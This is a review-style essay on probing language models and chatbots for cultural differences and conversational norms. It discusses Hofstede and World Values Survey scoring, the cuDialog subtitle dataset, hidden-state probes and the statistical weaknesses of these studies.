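# Do Dialogue Systems Capture Cultural Differences? The Evidence from Probing Language Models

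## Culture, conversational norms and the ways of testing a language model for them

Societies differ in their rules for making offers, refusing them, thanking people and disagreeing. Suppose a visitor gets up to leave and the host says, "Please stay for dinner." In much of the English-speaking world, a visitor with a free evening can say "Thanks, I'd love to." In China that answer is often out of place, because the invitation may be just a warm way of saying goodbye. Chinese speakers normally refuse several times before they accept an invitation or an offer, according to CARLA's *Chinese Refusals*, a guide for language learners from the University of Minnesota that draws on a 1995 study by Chen, Ye and Zhang. The visitor can tell whether the offer was sincere by how the host responds to a refusal. A host who was only being polite drops the matter with something like "next time, then", while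 a host who wants company insists, says it's no trouble and describes the dinner as a casual get-together.

A conversational norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to speak in a given situation. Grammars and dictionaries do little to explain these norms, since a polite refusal and a sincere one can use the same words. People learn the norms from the conversations they grow up with. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, much of which contains such conversations or remarks about them. Since about 2022, researchers have devised tests of whether the models have also learned the differences between societies. Most early tests measured values, meaning what people in a society consider important, rather than ways of talking.

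### From a pretrained model to a chatbot

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from large amounts of text, before anyone trains it for a particular task. One kind predicts missing words from the words on both sides of the gap, and it cannot hold a conversation. During training, the software hides some of the words in a passage, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the hidden one, and the software then adjusts the network slightly to make the true word more probable. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, tested three models of this kind, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R. Each had learned from text in about a hundred languages, mBERT and XLM from Wikipedia and XLM-R from a much larger collection of web pages.

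Models of the GPT family predict the next word from the words before it, so they can write text one word at a time. A model with only this training merely continues a text, and it may follow a question with three more questions. To turn it into a dialogue system, a program that converses with people, developers train it further. According to Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, OpenAI made ChatGPT from a GPT-3 model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare candidate answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the model further to give answers those people would prefer.

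The results of testing a gap-filling model for culture may not hold for a chatbot, or vice versa. A gap-filling model gives only probabilities, which reflect the text it learned from. A chatbot answers in words, but its answers also reflect the views of the people who judged what a good answer was.

### What researchers mean by culture

Hofstede, the Dutch researcher behind one of the surveys described below, called culture "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one human group apart from another. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of 127 publications on language technology, uses a broader working definition that includes the ideas, shared language and social practices that arise from people's interactions in a society. Neither definition gives an experimenter much to measure. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich,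 Frank and colleagues, 2022) proposes a division into four elements that is more useful for that purpose.

Linguistic form and style is how people phrase what they say. A Polish speaker can offer help with an imperative, but an English speaker would find that rude and ask a question instead. German speakers tend to be direct in a way that can offend in English. Common ground is the knowledge that members of a group assume they share, such as the difference between a cup and a mug, or how and why people hold a wedding. Aboutness, as Hershcovich and colleagues call it, is what people care to talk about. Researchers often test software on beer reviews, which mean little where nobody drinks beer. Values are what a group considers good or desirable, and they can make the same reviews offensive as well as irrelevant.

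Conversational norms fall mainly under form and style, which include politeness and directness, but they also involve common ground. The visitor in the Chinese example has to refuse in suitable words and also know that hosts issue invitations they do not mean. When two people lack that shared knowledge, the hearer understands the sentence but misses what the speaker meant, which linguists call pragmatic failure.

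The distinction between norms and values matters most for interpreting the test results. Liu and colleagues define norms as rules or principles that govern behaviour, and values as beliefs and desirable ends that people rank by importance. The two influence each other (Hershcovich and colleagues give the example of levels of formality in Japanese, which reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society), but neither determines the other. Two societies could prize hospitality equally and still disagree about whether a guest should accept an offer the first time it is made. A model could then reproduce both societies' answers to a question about the importance of hospitality and still respond inappropriately to an offer.

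### The two surveys most used as a yardstick

To decide whether a model has captured a cultural difference, researchers need data on how people differ. Most of that data comes from two surveys of values.

Hofstede drew on questionnaires filled in by IBM employees. His first study, published in 1980, covered 40 countries, and Arora and colleagues put the number of participants at 116,000. He used the answers to score countries on a few cultural dimensions, of which there are now six. Power distance is the degree to which the less powerful members of a society accept and expect unequal power. Individualism is a preference for loose social ties, where people look after themselves and their immediate families. Masculinity is a preference for achievement, assertiveness and material reward, and uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with ambiguous situations. Long-term orientation covers thrift and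 education as preparation for the future, and indulgence is the freedom to enjoy life and have fun.

The current version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 questions on these matters, four for each dimension, and every question has five numbered answers. A score comes from the average answers in a country by a formula of one general shape:

score = a(Q1 − Q2) + b(Q3 − Q4) + constant

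For power distance the survey's manual sets a at 35 and b at 25, and the questions are numbers 07, 02, 20 and 23:

power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + constant

m07 is the country's mean answer to question 07, and so on. The table shows the four questions in shortened form, with invented means for two countries.

| Question | Answer 1 | Answer 5 | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
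| 07: importance of being consulted by your boss | utmost | very little or none | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 02: importance of a boss you can respect | utmost | very little or none | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 20: how often subordinates fear to contradict their boss | never | always | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 23: avoid structures that give a subordinate two bosses | strongly agree | strongly disagree | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Country A gets 35 × 0.9 + 25 × 1.0 = 56.5, plus the constant. Country B gets 35 × (−0.2) + 25 × (−0.4) = −17, plus the constant. The constant is the same for both, so it shifts the scores to a convenient range without changing the 73.5-point gap between them. With a constant of 30, the scores would be 86.5 and 13. The scores in Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015), the official list of country scores, run from about 0 to 100, with a few later results just outside that range.

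The large weights are harmless in surveys of people, because one answer barely changes an average over hundreds of respondents. But when a chatbot gives a single answer to question 07, a change of one step on the five-point scale, say from "very important" to "of moderate importance", moves its power distance score by 35 points, a third of the whole range.

Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested the questionnaire itself by putting the questions for three of the dimensions to 22,863 people, most of them students, in 57 countries. The four questions in each set should vary together from country to country if they measure one thing. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for this, should exceed 0.70, but it was 0.04 for individualism, −0.71 for power distance and 0.31 for indulgence. The new country scores also correlated only weakly with the published ones, at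 0.23, 0.17 and 0.28 respectively.

Hofstede had set out a defence against findings of this sort in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013). He wrote that researchers should compare only samples matched in everything except nationality, and that a new sample will usually reproduce the differences between countries even though it cannot reproduce the published scores. This defence does little to answer the findings here, because a correlation ignores any shift that affects all countries equally and so tests exactly the differences that Hofstede expected to survive. Gerlach and Eriksson also repeated the consistency check on a closely matched group, 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, and the highest alpha was 0.37. A model whose answers fail to track the published scores is thus in much the same position as these students. The published scores also change. The Culture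 Factor, a consultancy that publishes country scores, confirms in its *Frequently asked questions* that the score for American individualism dropped markedly after a revision based on a 2017 study. That drop did not require any change in Americans' views, and a chatbot's match with American culture could change in the same way.

The World Values Survey has a firmer empirical base. An international network of researchers has run it since 1981, in waves about five years apart, with nationally representative samples. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2020, covered 57 countries, according to Arora and colleagues. The survey publishes results for each question, under headings such as religious values, migration, security and trust, so a researcher can compare a model's answers with people's on a single question without a formula. Both surveys report by country, which is a rough proxy for culture.

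Neither has much to do with conversation. Of Hofstede's 24 questions, number 20 comes closest, since it is about contradicting a boss, which people do by talking. But respondents report only how often subordinates are afraid to do so, which doesn't show how a person in that country would phrase a disagreement.

### Ways of testing a model

Fill-in-the-blank probes suit models that predict hidden words. Arora and colleagues turned survey questions into sentences such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" and compared the model's probabilities for "important" and "unimportant" in the blank. The score is the log probability of "important" minus that of "unimportant", so it is positive when "important" is more likely. They translated the sentences into 13 languages, each tied to one country, and treated differences in score between languages as the model's differences between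 cultures.

A survey prompt puts a survey question directly to a chatbot. Cao and colleagues opened each question with a phrase such as "For an average Chinese" and listed the five answers for ChatGPT to choose from. They asked in English and also in the language of the country concerned, a variation known as local-language prompting. This makes the translation part of the test. Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page offers more than twenty translations contributed by other researchers, with a warning that they have had no quality control.

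Hidden-state probes examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, rather than the output itself. A researcher can train a small classifier to predict a property, such as a speaker's nationality, from these activations. If the classifier succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the information is present in the network, though the model may not use it when it writes.

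Behavioural tests put the model into a conversation and judge how it behaves. *We Politely Insist* (2025), for instance, contains 450 role-play scenarios about taarof, Iranian ritual politeness, each annotated with the culturally expected behaviour. Such tests come closest to measuring conversational norms, but they take more work because someone who knows the norm has to define a proper reply. They also guard against a weakness of direct questioning. Liu and colleagues point out that a model's answers about an issue do not always match its behaviour in conversation.

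### Comparing a model with a survey

A log-probability and a score from 0 to 100 are on different scales, so researchers rarely subtract one from the other. They ask whether the two put the countries in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a survey and a model give these power distance scores for five countries:

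| Country | Survey score | Survey rank | Model score | Model rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 54 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 65 | 2 | 56 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 35 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 5 | 51 | 4 | 1 |

When no two countries tie, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of countries. Here S is 4 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8.

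This looks like a good result, but the survey scores span 60 points and the model's span only 6. A model can rank societies almost correctly while treating them as nearly identical, and the rank correlation will not show this. There are also only five countries, and one in fifteen random orderings of them would give a correlation of 0.8 or higher. With the 13 countries of Arora and colleagues, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.55 to pass the conventional test of significance, so a weak result there may reflect either a weak match or the small number of countries.

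The results also depend on what the researcher ranks. Arora and colleagues ranked countries on one dimension at a time, so the constant in Hofstede's formula drops out. Cao and colleagues ranked the six dimension scores within each country. Each dimension has its own constant, so the constants do not drop out of this comparison. Cao and colleagues set them all to zero for ChatGPT's scores, and the order of those scores, and therefore the correlation, depends partly on that choice.

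Researchers have drawn four conclusions from tests like these. The first is that language models do encode culture, because they learn the cultural differences in their training text. The second, from Arora and colleagues, is that models do differ from language to language, but not in the ways that surveys show people differ. The third is that chatbots flatten the differences between societies. Cao and colleagues conclude that asking questions in English makes ChatGPT's answers vary less between societies and biases them toward American culture. The fourth is that survey tests cannot show which culture a model has, or whether it has one.

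## The view that language models encode cultural differences

Films from Seoul and Stockholm differ in what their characters talk about and how they talk, and so do the novels, web pages and forum posts that language models learn from. A model that predicts words well should pick up these differences, because knowing where a text comes from helps to predict what comes next. As this view predicts, researchers have been able to identify which society a dialogue comes from, using either the dialogue alone or a model's activations. It is less clear what they detected, because a text can contain clues to its country without containing any conventions about how to refuse or disagree.

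### Film dialogue from 13 countries

The main attempt to recover culture from dialogue is cuDialog, a dataset that Cao, Chen and Hershcovich (2024) presented in *Bridging Cultural Nuances in Dialogue Agents through Cultural Value Surveys*. All three had worked on the 2023 study of ChatGPT. The models they tested came out between 2018 and 2020 and were far smaller than today's chatbots, so the results are now of historical interest. The design is still interesting because it uses conversation, while most early tests used survey questions.

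The dialogues come from OpenSubtitles, a large collection of film and television subtitles, and all are in English. The researchers had first plotted how mBERT represents subtitles in five languages, and each language formed its own cluster, so a classifier could have told those countries apart by language alone. The researchers kept five genres and 13 countries: the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Germany, Canada, Italy, South Korea, India, Spain, Australia, China and Sweden.

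Each dialogue has five sentences of history, followed by a three-sentence reply that a dialogue system should predict. It is labelled with the film's country and that country's six Hofstede scores, which for a German film are 35, 67, 66, 65, 83 and 40. Each genre has between 137,000 and 173,000 dialogues from 923 films, and no film appears in both the training and the test set. The test set has 104 films per genre, an average of eight per country, so the results are based on far fewer independent cases than dialogues.

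In the classification task, a network receives all eight sentences and picks one of the 13 countries. Its score is F1, which combines recall and precision. For Japanese action films, BERT found 80% of the Japanese dialogues (recall), and 92% of the dialogues it labelled Japanese were Japanese (precision). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, here 85%. Guessing would give about 8%. Averaged over countries, the four networks scored between 75% and 88%, depending on the genre.

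In the regression task, the network receives only the five sentences of history and estimates the six Hofstede scores. The table gives BERT's F1 for naming the country and the rank correlation between estimated and published scores for four other networks.

| Genre | BERT, F1 (%) | mBART | mT5 | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 88.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Comedy | 76.8 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
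| Drama | 83.8 | 0.86 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Romance | 82.6 | 0.86 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Crime | 85.7 | 0.87 | 0.78 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

mBART and mT5 are multilingual, while T5 and BART learned mainly from English. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in pretraining. But BERT and RoBERTa, which also learned from English, named the country slightly better than their multilingual relatives did, so the subtitles evidently contain enough for an English-only network to work with. T5 and BART did worse than a constant guess at the average score would have done. That looks more like failed training than like ignorance of culture.

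A correlation of 0.88 with Hofstede's scores does not show that the network learned about values, because 13 countries supply only 13 distinct sets of six scores. A network that recognises a German film can output the German scores without having learned anything about power distance, and it could have learned six random numbers per country in the same way. The regression is therefore close to the classification task. Showing that the network connects dialogue with values would require training it on 12 countries and having it estimate the scores of the thirteenth, but Cao and colleagues trained on all 13.

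### What gives the country away

A dialogue in which Giulia takes the train to Bologna is easy to identify as Italian, regardless of how the speakers behave. The researchers' cleaning steps dealt with short passages, emojis and encoding errors, but apparently didn't remove the names of people and places.

Translation is another clue to where a film comes from. Nine of the 13 countries make most of their films in languages other than English, and their English subtitles come partly from human translators and partly from software. *Found in Translation* (2017) reports that a classifier can tell translated from original English with over 95% accuracy using only function words such as "of" and "but", or only the sequence of parts of speech, so the result doesn't depend on names or topics. The passages were long, however, at about 2,000 words and punctuation marks each. *An Investigation of Translationese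 in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for English with a broader set of linguistic features.

Machine-translated text also carries traces of its source language. In *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021) machine-translated sentences from nine languages into English, added original English sentences, and trained a classifier to identify the source language. On passages of 5 to 50 words, it was right 34% of the time for Google's translations and 44% for Microsoft's, compared with 10% for guessing. Above 1,000 words, it was right more than 99% of the time. The dialogues in cuDialog average about 71 tokens (words or parts of words), near the short end of this range. Translation traces alone would probably not produce an F1 of 85%, but they add to whatever the names reveal.

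They also cannot explain how BERT told the English-speaking countries apart. Its F1 for action films was 94% for both the United States and Australia, 88% for Canada and 85% for Britain, and most of those films needed no translation. BERT may have used slang, spelling and place names, as well as real differences in how people speak to one another. A version of cuDialog with neutral placeholders for names would help separate these.

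Cao and colleagues suggest that crime and action films are easy to classify because societies differ in things like gun ownership, and that comedies are hard because jokes lose their effect in translation. If they are right, the classifier did best when cultures differed in what characters talk about, and worst on comedy, which depends heavily on how they say it.

The networks had also learned to tell the 13 countries apart by training on cuDialog's own labels. When the researchers plotted mT5's representations of 2,500 dialogues from five countries, the countries were mixed together before this training and clearly separate after it. The classification results therefore show that subtitles contain enough information for a network to learn the differences, but not that the pretrained model already encoded them. The plot doesn't prove that the pretrained model lacked this information either,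 because two dimensions can hide differences present in the full representations.

### Adding culture scores to a dialogue system

Cao and colleagues also tried using the scores to write replies. The encoder in this type of system turns the dialogue history into hidden states, which are lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the reply from them. A regression network first estimates the six scores from the history. The software then stretches each score to the length of the hidden states and attaches it to them at every layer, so the decoder uses both the history and the scores.

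The researchers compared this system with one they had trained on the same dialogues without the scores. BLEU, the main measure, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many words and short word sequences a reply shares with the actual lines in the film.

| Genre | mBART without scores | mBART with scores | mT5 without scores | mT5 with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 23.48 | 23.44 | 2.24 | 2.41 |
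| Comedy | 2.60 | 8.90 | 2.27 | 2.68 |
| Drama | 2.43 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| Romance | 14.91 | 14.13 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Crime | 12.11 | 12.95 | 2.14 | 2.36 |

The paper reports improvement in four genres, with romance as the exception. mBART's BLEU also fell very slightly in action, although two other similarity measures rose. In drama, BLEU rose, but two other similarity measures and the variety of wording fell. The only large change is in comedy, where the baseline is odd. Training on cuDialog without the scores had raised mBART's BLEU from 2.13 to 23.48 in action but only from 2.34 to 2.60 in comedy. Much of the comedy gain may come from a training run that went better the second time, whether or not the cultural information helped.

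An overlap of 23 with the script is surprising, because many different replies can follow the same five lines. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) found in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* that 34% of the test samples in another selection from OpenSubtitles were identical to training samples. When they removed the duplicates, one model's score on BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs, fell from about 15 to about 3. Splitting by film, as cuDialog does, prevents much of this duplication. But Wen and colleagues also found that versions of one film can have separate identifiers, as the Korean comedy *My Sassy Girl* and its American remake do. They did not test cuDialog, so memorised lines are only a possible reason for mBART's high scores.

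Even a clear gain in BLEU would not show that a reply suits a culture. The paper's example comes from an Italian film about the murder of Pier Paolo Pasolini. The preceding dialogue is about crimes that go unpunished, and in the script the next speaker denies having any truth to tell. The system with culture scores answered that it was a pacifist and not a communist, and would not talk about hatred in public. Cao and colleagues consider this reply closer to the script in topic and attitude than the baseline's. They may be right, but it does not decline to answer in a recognisably Italian way. They also acknowledge the opposite problem, that a suitable reply scores badly if it differs from the one in the film.

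### Whether value scores say anything about how people talk

The system above assumes that answers to a questionnaire about work and life are relevant to conversation. cuDialog doesn't test this. The researchers did not compare the Hofstede scores with a plain country label or with random numbers, so any benefit could come from marking the country. The dataset also gives every character in a country's films the same six scores. Different countries can also have nearly identical scores. The United States and Australia differ by no more than five points on any dimension, so if Americans and Australians decline invitations differently, a dialogue system could hardly learn this from the scores.

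Experiments on newer models provide some evidence on the link between values and behaviour. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 9,261 everyday situations based on published descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a colleague in Thailand has presented a project plan with several errors, and the question is how to give feedback. The prompts named the country, stated a relevant value ("Avoiding harm or offense to others is important"), stated the norm itself (people avoid direct criticism), or combined these.

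The tests covered three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. When given only the value, the models picked the customary behaviour from two options 82% to 94% of the time. When they had to give advice in their own words, only 61% to 75% of their answers fitted the custom. On the same situations, 63% to 77% of answers fitted when the models were given the country without the value, and 76% to 89% when they were given both. When they were given the country and the norm, at least 93% of answers fitted across all situations.

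Knowing a culture's values therefore narrows the choice of what to say but does not determine it. Someone who knows only that Thais wish to avoid offence might hint at the errors, raise them later in private or say nothing. The conditions were also more favourable than in cuDialog, because Arif and colleagues supplied a value that fitted the situation, whereas cuDialog used Hofstede's scores, which are national averages. This evidence is about models, and people may connect values and speech more closely. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a visitor could work out from a country's individualism score how many times to refuse a dinner invitation.

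### Reading a property from hidden states

A hidden-state probe is a more direct way to find out what a pretrained model has learned, because it leaves the model unchanged. Belinkov (2021) defines the procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher runs a set of texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. Averaged over the words of a text, they form a single list of numbers, *h*, from which the classifier predicts the property. If the property is nationality and the options are British and Chinese, a linear probe computes

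p(Chinese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where *w* contains one weight for each activation and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. As a toy example with two activations, let h = (0.5, −1), w = (2, −1) and b = 0. Then w · h = 1 + 1 = 2, and the probability is 0.88. Real models have thousands of activations per layer. For more than two classes, the probe has a set of weights for each class and turns the resulting sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

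A flexible probe may reach high accuracy by memorising the answers instead of finding them in the model. To check for this in probes that predict parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred. These labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what the model encodes.

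*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a safeguard against overrating probes. Belinkov cautions that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences, and nationality is at least as broad a property. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) describes knowledge of mythology inside 18 open models that often does not appear in their output. To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers need causal tests, which alter the internal states and measure the effect on the output.

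### Nationality in academic writing

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, used a linear probe to study writing style rather than values. They had Gemma-3-4b-it, a small chatbot from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles from 45 prompts, each in six versions. Each version asked the model to write as a British or Chinese academic with a particular role and language of instruction. At layer 18, the probe identified the assigned nationality in 97% of cases in cross-validation and in all 54 held-out texts.

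Accuracy dropped to 50% with randomly shuffled nationality labels. Jackson and colleagues report this drop as selectivity, but their check is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control task. In that task, a word keeps its random label when it recurs in the test, so a probe can score well by memorising the labels. Shuffled labels on 270 separate texts follow no pattern that could carry over to a new text, so any sound probe should score about 50%, however much it can memorise.

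The larger difficulty is that every prompt stated the nationality. The researchers recorded activations only for the words the model generated, but those activations still depend on the prompt, since a language model computes each new word from everything before it. Their probes also recovered the role with 94% accuracy and the language of instruction with 88%, and the prompt stated both. In a further test, the researchers trained the probe on one group of prompts and applied it to another. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 93%, with five of the six combinations above 84%. The topic is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy, but the prompts in every group stated the nationality. The experiment had no condition that omitted the nationality or replaced it with a meaningless label such as "group A", so the result may show only that the activations contained information from the instructions.

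The texts support this reading. A classifier could not identify the nationality from their words alone, and the researchers found no significant difference in sentence structure or in the use of hedges such as "perhaps", which appeared in 6.6% of the British sentences and 8.3% of the Chinese ones. The texts differed only at the positions where the probe's signal was strongest, where the British ones had more hedges (3.4% against 2.3%) and more boosters, words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim. Studies of human authors support this pattern only partly at best. One comparison of journal abstracts, which Jackson and colleagues cite, found fewer hedges but more boosters in Chinese-medium journals. The model may well associate the two nationalities with different styles, but selecting the most distinctive positions and looking for differences there tends to exaggerate them.

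### Probes without a stated country

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries and regions and removed the country names so that probes could not rely on a stated nationality. They then trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The best probe reached an average F1 of 53%, compared with 4.5% for guessing, and F1 exceeded 30% at every layer. A perfect score was impossible because many statements, such as one about the popularity of tea, fit several countries. They also found a component of the activations that responds to olives and olive oil and is shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

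This is the best evidence that a pretrained model's internal states distinguish cultures without a label to copy. However, the probe recovers knowledge about dishes, institutions and places, and someone can know a country's cuisine well without knowing its etiquette, such as not accepting an invitation too quickly. The knowledge is also uneven across countries. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that linear probes on another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, separated Sudan and Jordan well from other Arab countries, but Palestine and Syria much less well.

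To study values, Arif and colleagues measured the distances between countries in the internal representations of three models and compared them with distances in the World Values Survey, using the 43 countries that appear in both. The correlations were 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52. The prompts named the country, but a name that served only as a label would not put countries with similar survey answers close together, so the models must have learned something about how the countries relate. What they learned may not be the countries' values, because neighbouring countries often share a language, a religion and a history, and texts that mention them together could produce a similar arrangement.

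## The view that models' cultural differences do not match those among people

A model may have learned which countries resemble each other and still answer a survey quite differently from the people who live there. Arora and colleagues were the first to test this systematically, in a study they released in 2022 and published at a workshop in 2023. They concluded that pretrained models give different answers in different languages, but that these differences only weakly match those among people. They tested three models, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, which fill in missing words and which chatbots have since displaced. Their test covered values but not ways of talking.

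### From survey questions to scores

Arora and colleagues drew their fill-in-the-blank statements from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey. Some are completed with "important" or "unimportant", as in "Religion is ___ to me". Others take "agree" or "disagree", such as one about whether children suffer when a woman works for pay. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), who later reused the remaining 237 statements in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, report that two of the World Values Survey's 13 categories were dropped because their questions could not be rewritten in this form.

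The researchers machine-translated the statements into Romanian, Greek, Urdu, Farsi, Tagalog, Indonesian, German, Malay, Bengali, Serbian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Korean, and checked the translations in six of these languages. To represent a country, a language had to be official there, have most of its speakers in that country or a fairly small region, and have a Wikipedia with at least 10,000 articles. These rules exclude English, Spanish and Arabic, which many countries share. The languages still don't match countries exactly. Bengali, for instance, represents Bangladesh but is also the main language of the Indian state of West Bengal.

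A statement's score is the log probability of one option minus that of the other. Suppose a model is given "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" in two languages, A and B. In language A, it gives the word for "important" a probability of 0.08 and the word for "unimportant" 0.002. The first is 40 times as likely, so the score is the natural logarithm of 40, or 3.69. In language B, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.006, a ratio of 5, so the score is 1.61. (The rest of the probability goes to other words, such as "good" or "difficult".) Both scores are positive, so the model favours "important" in both languages, but more strongly in A. Arora and colleagues would then check whether people in country A attach more importance to time at home than people in country B.

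The models' scores differed significantly for 42% to 51% of country pairs on the World Values Survey statements, depending on the model, but for only 0% to 10% on Hofstede's questions. The three models often disagreed with one another. No model's scores correlated significantly with the survey results for any Hofstede dimension or World Values Survey category.

### Whether the differences between languages are cultural

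Thirteen countries form 78 pairs. At a 5% significance threshold, about four of those pairs would appear to differ even if a model treated all the languages alike. On Hofstede's questionnaire, between zero and about eight pairs differ significantly, which is weak evidence of any difference. On the World Values Survey, 33 to 40 pairs do, which is far too many to be chance. The survey also has about ten times as many statements as Hofstede's questionnaire has questions, which makes a small but consistent difference easier to detect.

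A steady difference between two languages can have little to do with culture, and one possible cause is word frequency. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a test of social stereotypes in gap-filling models, warns that a name like John may get a high probability just because it is common in the training data. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) considers the extreme case where every word of the sentence is hidden. The model's predictions then depend only on how common the candidate words are, yet a bias score computed from them can still be skewed.

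Kurita and colleagues proposed a correction in 2019, which *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) describes. The researcher measures a word's probability twice, once in the full sentence and once with the informative part of the sentence also hidden, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. In the example above, the model also has to fill in "___ is ___". The table continues the example with invented baselines.

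| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence: "important", "unimportant" | 0.080, 0.002 | 0.030, 0.006 |
| Score | 3.69 | 1.61 |
| Topic hidden: "important", "unimportant" | 0.040, 0.001 | 0.010, 0.008 |
| Baseline score | 3.69 | 0.22 |
| Score minus baseline | 0.00 | 1.39 |

In language A, "important" is 40 times as likely as its opposite whatever the sentence is about, so mentioning time at home adds nothing, whereas in language B it makes a clear difference. Correcting for how likely each word is regardless of topic reverses the order of the two countries. The score that Arora and colleagues used doesn't make this correction. It subtracts one pole from the other, which removes anything that affects both words equally, but not a difference in how common they are.

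This matters more because the same pair of words recurs in many statements. If the Korean word for "unimportant" is rare, every statement that uses it shifts in the same direction, and a significance test that treats the statements as separate observations will count one fact about vocabulary as dozens of facts about Korean values. Some of the 33 to 40 pairs may have arisen this way.

Synonyms cause a related problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that different words for the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. If a language has several everyday words for "important", the model divides the probability among them, so the one the researcher chose scores lower than it would in a language with a single obvious choice. They also recommend adjusting each answer's score for how likely that answer was to begin with.

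Results can also depend on tokenization, the way a model cuts text into pieces. A word may be one piece in German and three in Tagalog, so researchers must decide how to combine the probabilities of the pieces. Such decisions can be decisive even in English. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that for some models, reading the probability of the letter "A" with or without a preceding space could change more than half of the answers to World Values Survey questions. Translation also adds noise, since the nearest equivalent of "important" in another language may be stronger or more formal.

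*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) avoids most of these problems by testing models trained only on English and varying the country instead of the language. However, this tests what English text contains about Pakistan or Vietnam, whereas Arora and colleagues wanted to know what the models had learned from writing by Pakistani and Vietnamese people.

The disagreement between models also suggests that their scores don't mainly reflect culture. mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, so if their scores mainly reflected the values in Romanian or Turkish articles, both models should show largely the same differences between the two languages. The models' different vocabularies and training procedures are a more likely source of the disagreement than cultural differences.

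### Whether thirteen countries are enough to find a match

The other part of the conclusion, that the models' differences do not match people's, rests on correlations that were not statistically significant. How strongly they support that conclusion depends on statistical power, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) define in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* as the probability that an experiment will detect a real effect. They found that underpowered experiments are common in language technology.

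The next table gives the approximate power of a test with 13 countries, using the standard approximation for correlations. The power is slightly lower for rank correlations.

| True correlation | Chance of a significant result with 13 countries | Countries needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 14 |

A model whose scores had a true correlation of 0.5 with the survey, a respectable match, would fail this test more often than not. A single non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch.

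Arora and colleagues had many such results, however. They tested three models on six Hofstede dimensions and 11 categories of the World Values Survey, which gave 51 correlations, none of them significant. If the true correlation had been 0.5 every time, about 21 should have been significant, and at 0.3 about eight or nine. The 51 tests are not independent, because they share the same countries and related models, but a good match on every topic would almost certainly have produced at least one significant correlation. A weak match, or a good one on only a few topics, could have gone unnoticed.

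The models' failure to match the World Values Survey is stronger evidence for this view than their failure to match Hofstede's published scores, because Gerlach and Eriksson's human respondents did not reproduce Hofstede's scores well either.

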